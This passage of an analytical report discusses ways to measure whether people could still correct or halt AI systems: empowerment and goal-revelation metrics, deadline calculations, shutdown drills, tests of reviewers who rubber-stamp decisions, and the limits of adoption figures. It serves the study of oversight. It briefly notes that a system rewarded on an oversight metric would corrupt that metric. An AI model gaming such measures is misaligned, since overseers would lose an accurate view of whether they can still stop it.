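where e is the highest average failure rate compatible with the person's individual power, and h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e). The floor is zero once failure is as common as it would be under random guessing. For two goals that each succeed 90% of the time, e is 0.1 and the floor is 0.53 bits.

None of the bounds works in reverse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person with four possible goals, three turns and a board of seven on-off switches that affect none of the goals. The robot can let either the switches or the goals respond to the person:

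| What the robot allows | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches only | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Goals only | 3.7 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

On each turn the person can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing, which gives eight choices, or 3 bits, so three turns give 9 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the useless switches, and adding more switches or turns would widen the gap without limit. A public that could adjust hundreds of minor AI rules but could not stop anything would be in a similar position.

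Goal revelation can also be high when attainment is zero. Suppose a person has two goals and attains whichever they pursue 90% of the time, so that revelation is 0.9 bits. Someone then swaps the controls, so that pursuing either goal brings about the other. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer the person's goal from what happens, so revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. This fault would show up in a regression as a negative slope.

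Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments to see how the measures behave in cases that weren't designed to separate them. Each environment had 50 states, and in every state a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, each of which was a goal. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Two random picks from 50 states would agree 2% of the time.

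The measures agreed more closely than these figures suggest. On average, the state with the highest floor ranked higher on goal revelation than about 96% of the states in its environment. But the simulations contained no useless switches or swapped controls, either of which could have eliminated the agreement.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a lower bound on goal revelation that a company could calculate from its system's usage records. The calculation requires knowing how often people attain the goal they are pursuing and how often they would attain a goal by chance. With four goals, a success rate of 75% and a chance rate of 25%, revelation is at least 0.79 bits. They recommend using this figure to monitor a system but not to train it, since rewarding the system for a high measurement would corrupt the measurement.

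Records cover only goals that people have pursued, so they contain nothing about a halt if nobody has tried to bring one about.

Applying these results to a society is an extrapolation. The proofs concern one robot and one human, who has one goal at a time, and both can see everything that matters. Treating the public as the human, and its institutions and AI systems as the robot, would leave out disagreement, the difficulty of coordinating, and conflicts between people. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite experiments in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56% of randomly generated environments. The two counterexamples are still useful, because a measure that fails with one person and one robot cannot be trusted to work for a country.

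### What the greatest permitted effort could achieve by a date

A more practical approach is to choose one outcome and one deadline, assume people do as much as they are permitted to, and calculate whether they would succeed. *The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, 2018) does this for global warming by calculating how late governments could start cutting emissions and still have a good chance of keeping warming in 2100 below a chosen limit.

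They first built a simple model of carbon dioxide and temperature that reproduces the average and the spread of a large set of climate simulations. They assumed that emissions grow by 1% a year until governments act, and that the share of renewable energy then rises steadily from its 2015 level of 14% until emissions reach zero. They tried later and later starting years until the chance of staying below the limit fell too low. The table gives the points of no return they found without technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air:

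| Effort once governments act | Below 2°C, 67% chance | Below 2°C, 90% chance | Below 1.5°C, 67% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable share rises by 2 points a year | 2035 | 2026 | 2018 |
| Renewable share rises by 5 points a year | 2045 | 2036 | 2027 |
| Emissions stop at once | 2051 | 2042 | 2034 |

The point of no return comes later with greater effort and earlier with less tolerance of risk. Removing large amounts of carbon dioxide late in the century would delay the first date from 2035 to 2042. The dates also depend on the climate model. Changing its most influential parameter by 10% in either direction would move the 2051 date by six to eight years.

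The calculation contains every element needed to define reach: an outcome, a horizon, a drift, an input limit and an allowance for luck. Only some of these come from evidence. The climate model rests on physics and simulations, but Aengenheyster and colleagues chose the rates of 2 and 5 points a year as illustrations. The renewable share had risen only from 13.55% in 2005 to 14% in 2015, so even their moderate scenario required progress more than forty times as fast. Faster progress may still have been possible, because governments had not done all they could in those years, but the calculation does not prove that it was.

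The bottom row avoids this difficulty because it assumes that emissions stop instantly, and no government can cut them faster than that. If emissions keep growing until after 2051, no policy on emissions alone will give a 67% chance of staying below 2°C. This bound doesn't depend on assumptions about politics, but it only shows when the goal is certain to be missed, not when it is achievable in practice.

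The same kind of calculation applies to a halt. Suppose a government has to confirm that 60 data centres have stopped training new models, and a team of inspectors needs three days for each. Its usual five teams would take 36 days. If it reassigned everyone with the right skills, it might have 20 teams and finish in nine days. If companies could move their training abroad within two weeks, only the 20 teams would finish in time. Officials who reported just the normal inspection time would therefore wrongly suggest that the government could not confirm the halt before companies moved.

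### Rehearsals and past reversals

A calculation like this relies on figures that may be guesses, but a drill can replace some of them with measurements. Chin and colleagues divide a control system's work into sensing, deciding and intervening, and an AI company could time all three. Someone would send a realistic, unannounced warning, and observers would record when staff noticed it, when a person with authority decided to stop a training run, and when the run stopped. Chin and colleagues list ways such a process can fail, including indicators that lag behind events, decision paralysis and mistimed actions.

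*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests a smaller test for people who are supposed to check an AI system's decisions. Testers send them cases they should reject and see whether they do. Reviewers who approve everything are only "rubber-stamping". A reply to the post points out that this would catch the failures testers expect but could miss institutional ones. For example, a drill that ends when someone raises the alarm would miss a reviewer who spots a problem but says nothing for fear of legal liability, or an organisation that responds too slowly.

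A few successes are weak evidence of reliability. If a company stopped its training run in five drills out of five, the true success rate could still be as low as 55% at the usual 95% confidence level. If a reviewer caught all of 20 planted errors, they might be missing about 14% of such errors.

Short drills also understate how much harm a longer shutdown would do. The office that received 100,000 benefit claims a month could switch off its AI models for a day and clear the backlog later. After a month, its staff would have left 88,000 claims unprocessed, even with overtime. Drills lasting a week or more would show how quickly the problems build up, but at some point the drill itself would cause the harm it was meant to help people avoid.

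Researchers can also time reversals that people have already carried out, from the decision to its full effect. Doing this repeatedly could reveal a loss of reach before it was complete. In the model of runaway drift, responsiveness gave no warning of the edge at 0.5, but the time needed to undo a fixed amount of excess dependence rises as the country approaches it:

| Reduction in excess dependence | Years of full effort |
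|---|---|
| From 0.30 to 0.20 | 2.0 |
| From 0.40 to 0.30 | 3.5 |
| From 0.45 to 0.35 | 5.5 |

A country could detect a loss of reach from partial reversals, without attempting a full one. It would have to compare similar reversals made with similar effort, or it might mistake a half-hearted attempt for a loss of reach.

A record of past reversals also omits changes that people never managed to start. And a reversal may have been quick only because it was easy, like the withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026.

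### What figures on AI adoption leave out

AI adoption is easier to measure than responsiveness or reach, but a rise in AI use does not necessarily mean a loss of human influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that many proposed measures do not separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, if everyone used AI to write all their code, many people would reasonably see the AI as doing valuable work for them. The post suggests adding evidence such as user interviews, and asking whether people can predict what a system will do. It contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an AI model and picks from the results. A commenter adds that a piano greatly extends the music a person can compose, so relying on a tool can expand what people can do.

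*Who's in Charge?* warns that teams of people and AI might produce work that expresses different values from the work of people alone, and still outcompete them by being more efficient. Adoption figures would not reveal this either, because a survey of how many teams use AI would give the same result whether or not it was happening.

The most useful addition for reach would be a measure of how long users would take to manage without AI. Suppose two firms have identical adoption figures, with AI writing 90% of the code at each. One could stop using AI within a month because its engineers understand all of the code and could take over, while nobody at the other could maintain it.

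| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Regression slope | How outcomes move with small shifts in preferences | Limits outside the range of past opinion |
| Empowerment | How many different outcomes people could bring about | Whether those outcomes include any that people want |
| Individual power | How many goals people could attain, and how reliably | The loss of one important goal |
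| Goal revelation | Whether events depend on which goal people pursue | Whether people attain that goal |
| Chance of attaining a named goal | Whether a particular group could attain it by a date | Goals that nobody thought to name |
| Calculation of greatest effort | The last date on which people could start | Mistakes in the assumed input limit |
| Rehearsal | Delays and failures in carrying out a decision | Costs that build up after the drill ends |
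| Timing of past reversals | Whether similar changes are taking longer | Changes that people never managed to start |
| AI adoption figures | How much people use AI | Whether they could stop |
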